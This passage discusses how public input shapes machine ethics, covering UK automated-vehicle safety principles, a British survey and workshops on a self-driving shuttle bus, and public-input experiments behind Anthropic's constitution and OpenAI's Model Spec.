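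But the engineer can't tell how much it should count, and doesn't have to follow the report. The experts could recommend whatever they liked because their recommendations weren't binding. The European Commission and the EU's legislators kept the power to decide which recommendations, if any, would become law.

### Britain's safety principles

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to publish a statement of safety principles, which officials will use to judge whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The secretary must consult organisations that represent road users, the cause of road safety, and the businesses that make or operate the vehicles.

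This gives road users a more secure role than they had on Germany's commission. However, the minister chooses the organisations and does not have to do what they ask. "Road users" is also such a broad category that a minister could satisfy that part of the duty by consulting only a motoring club, though leaving out cyclists and pedestrians would be hard to defend in public.

Parliament has already decided that the principles must seek to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make Britain's roads safer than they would otherwise be. Those consulted can influence how officials pursue these aims, but can't replace them. Programs A and B would both make the roads much safer overall, so the second aim does not determine whether cyclists should get a fair share of the improvement. The statement of principles could determine this, so it is the most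 important document in the British system for anyone who walks or cycles.

The Department for Transport invited evidence on the principles between June and September 2025. Ministers had not yet committed to a text, so respondents could still influence what the principles would cover. At the time, the government aimed to have the whole Act in operation in the second half of 2027.

### Asking the British public about a bus

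Before Parliament passed the Act, the consultancy Reed Mobility led an effort to find out what the British public wanted. A road charity paid for it, and the partners included Humanising Autonomy, a company that makes software to predict pedestrians' behaviour. The team asked about a self-driving shuttle bus in a city, so the questions were more concrete than those in a general survey about automation.

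In an online survey in November 2022, participants rated 30 statements from 0 (completely disagree) to 10 (completely agree). Most were recruited through Facebook. The survey offered a prize draw and yielded 1,502 good-quality responses.

| Statement about the bus | Average rating |
|---|---|
| After a crash, it must share its data with government investigators | 8.94 |
| It should not break the rules of the road to avoid holding up traffic | 7.68 |
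| It should break the rules if that avoids a collision | 7.32 |
| It should take emergency action to avoid a pedestrian, even at some risk of injury to passengers | 6.96 |
| If it can't avoid hitting another vehicle, it should put its passengers first, even at others' expense | 5.23 |
| It should take more risks to make up time after a traffic jam | 3.39 |

A quarter of people chose the middle of the scale and the rest were spread widely on both sides, so the 5.23 does not mean that people were indifferent. More people were willing to endanger passengers for a pedestrian's sake. One plausible reason is that a pedestrian isn't protected by a vehicle, though the two questions differ in several ways.

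Fifteen people then attended one of two three-hour workshops in London, where they discussed similar cases and ranked eight values. Another nine accepted an invitation but did not come. The safety of other road users had the best average rank, at 2.93, followed by trust, legality and the safety of passengers, at 3.33. With so few people, a gap of 0.4 could easily be due to chance. The participants' reasons are more informative. One put other people's safety first "because they have not made a choice to use the bus", an argument that several of the developers interviewed by Milford and colleagues had also made.

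Survey and workshop participants may have agreed about breaking traffic rules more than it appears. Reed and colleagues were puzzled that survey participants wanted the bus to cross a white line to avoid hitting someone, while many workshop participants insisted that it always obey the law. But workshop participants had mainly discussed breaking rules to save time or to let an ambulance through, and survey participants also opposed breaking rules to keep traffic moving. One workshop participant who said the bus should not break the law immediately thought of an exception, a traffic light stuck on red.

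The team drew five "ethical red lines" from the answers:

- Self-driving vehicles should make the roads safer.
- The law should set clear rules for them.
- Saving time or money does not justify extra risk.
- Every road user should get equal protection.
- Operators may share data with bodies such as insurers and the police, if they do so openly and respect privacy.

Agreement on equal protection was weaker than the list suggests. When workshop participants discussed a moped following the bus too closely, one said that people who behave illegally are "fair game" and that the bus should protect a dog instead. Another wanted the bus to protect everyone, "even stupid people who are crossing the road". The team counted equal protection as a red line based on their own interpretation that it had broad support, not on a vote.

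The ban on taking risks to save time is also hard to apply. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that a bus could reduce risk by driving very slowly, which would make it useless as transport. Workshop participants saw this too, and one said they would "still be on the bus" if a human driver had not taken the small risk of edging out into a blocked junction.

The team had hoped to turn public values into a mathematical function that engineers could use, but concluded that people disagreed too much on many topics. They suggest showing people simulations instead, and adjusting one detail at a time. For example, if someone thinks a gap in traffic is large enough for the bus to pull out, the next person sees a slightly smaller gap. This would give engineers usable numbers, and a regulator could repeat the test with cyclists watching from the road.

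The red lines were not binding on any vehicle because no authority had promised to adopt them. The volunteers could influence a report, but only the government and manufacturers could make decisions.

### Anthropic's public constitution

Companies that make general-purpose AI have gone further in one respect, by putting public input directly into a model's training. Their systems answer questions, write documents and carry out tasks, so the moral trade-offs involved are more varied than a self-driving car's. A chatbot may have to weigh one person's request for information against the danger to someone else if the first person misuses it.

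Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a written list of principles that it calls a constitution. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, to see what the public would write instead. *Collective Constitutional AI* describes how they recruited about 1,000 American adults, chosen to resemble the population in age, gender, income and region. Participants voted on short statements about how an AI should behave and could add their own for others to vote on. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

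The researchers removed duplicate and unsuitable statements, kept the remaining ones that had broad support across different groups of voters, and reworded them as principles for training. About half of the ideas in the resulting constitution matched those in Anthropic's own. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and making AI accessible to people with disabilities.

Anthropic then trained one model on each constitution and compared the two models. They performed about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested. The tests do not show which model made better moral trade-offs.

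The method also handles trade-offs poorly. It selects statements that different groups accept, and people most readily accept statements that require them to give up nothing. Almost everyone can agree that an AI should be fair and honest. When groups want opposite things, the method selects neither side's statement, and something else determines how the trained model handles the conflict. If a car company used this method, "protect everybody" would pass easily, but the company would still not know how to divide the risk between passengers and cyclists.

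The public's constitution remained an experiment. When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the project to its own constitution, to encourage respect for disability rights. The participants therefore changed a commercial product, but Anthropic decided which of their principles to adopt.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, asked for public input when it already had a rulebook called the Model Spec. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it showed more than 1,000 people in 19 countries several possible answers to difficult requests and asked them to rank the answers and explain their choices. Its researchers compared the rankings with what the Model Spec implied and looked for changes that would reduce the disagreements.

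This method handles trade-offs better, because a person who ranks two answers has to give something up. For example, an answer that respects a user's freedom might be less cautious. But OpenAI chose the cases. The thousand participants also came from 19 countries, and an average of little more than 50 per country is too few to show what people in each country think.

Participants mostly agreed with the existing rules. OpenAI adopted some of the changes their answers suggested, mainly clarifications, and put off or rejected others. For example, it declined to allow more political content tailored to particular audiences because of the risk of large-scale manipulation. That may well have been wise, since a popular rule can still be dangerous, but it also shows that OpenAI had the final say. The company published what it had rejected and why, so outsiders could at least check whether it accepted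 only the advice that suited it.

### Who appears in the companies' rulebooks

Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a much longer constitution in January 2026. The main author, Amanda Askell, and Joe Carlsmith, who wrote much of the rest, both trained as philosophers. Ethicists therefore wrote most of the rules as employees of the company, rather than only advising its developers. Anthropic said it had sought feedback from outside experts and from earlier Claude models, and planned to keep consulting people in fields such as law, philosophy, theology and psychology. It did not describe a new survey of the public like the one in 2023.

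Both companies' documents also set out whose instructions a model should follow. Anthropic's constitution lists Anthropic, the businesses that build products with Claude, and the people using it. Claude is supposed to care about everyone else's interests too, but they can't give it instructions. The Model Spec has a similar order, with OpenAI's own rules at the top, then developers, then users.

Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot to write a letter pressing a tenant to move out. The landlord is the user, and the company has already decided how far the chatbot may go. Like a pedestrian in front of a self-driving car, the tenant did not choose the system, and she may not even know it was involved. A tenant like her might by chance have been among the thousand people in either company's study, but neither company set out to find people who had been affected by someone else's use of a chatbot.
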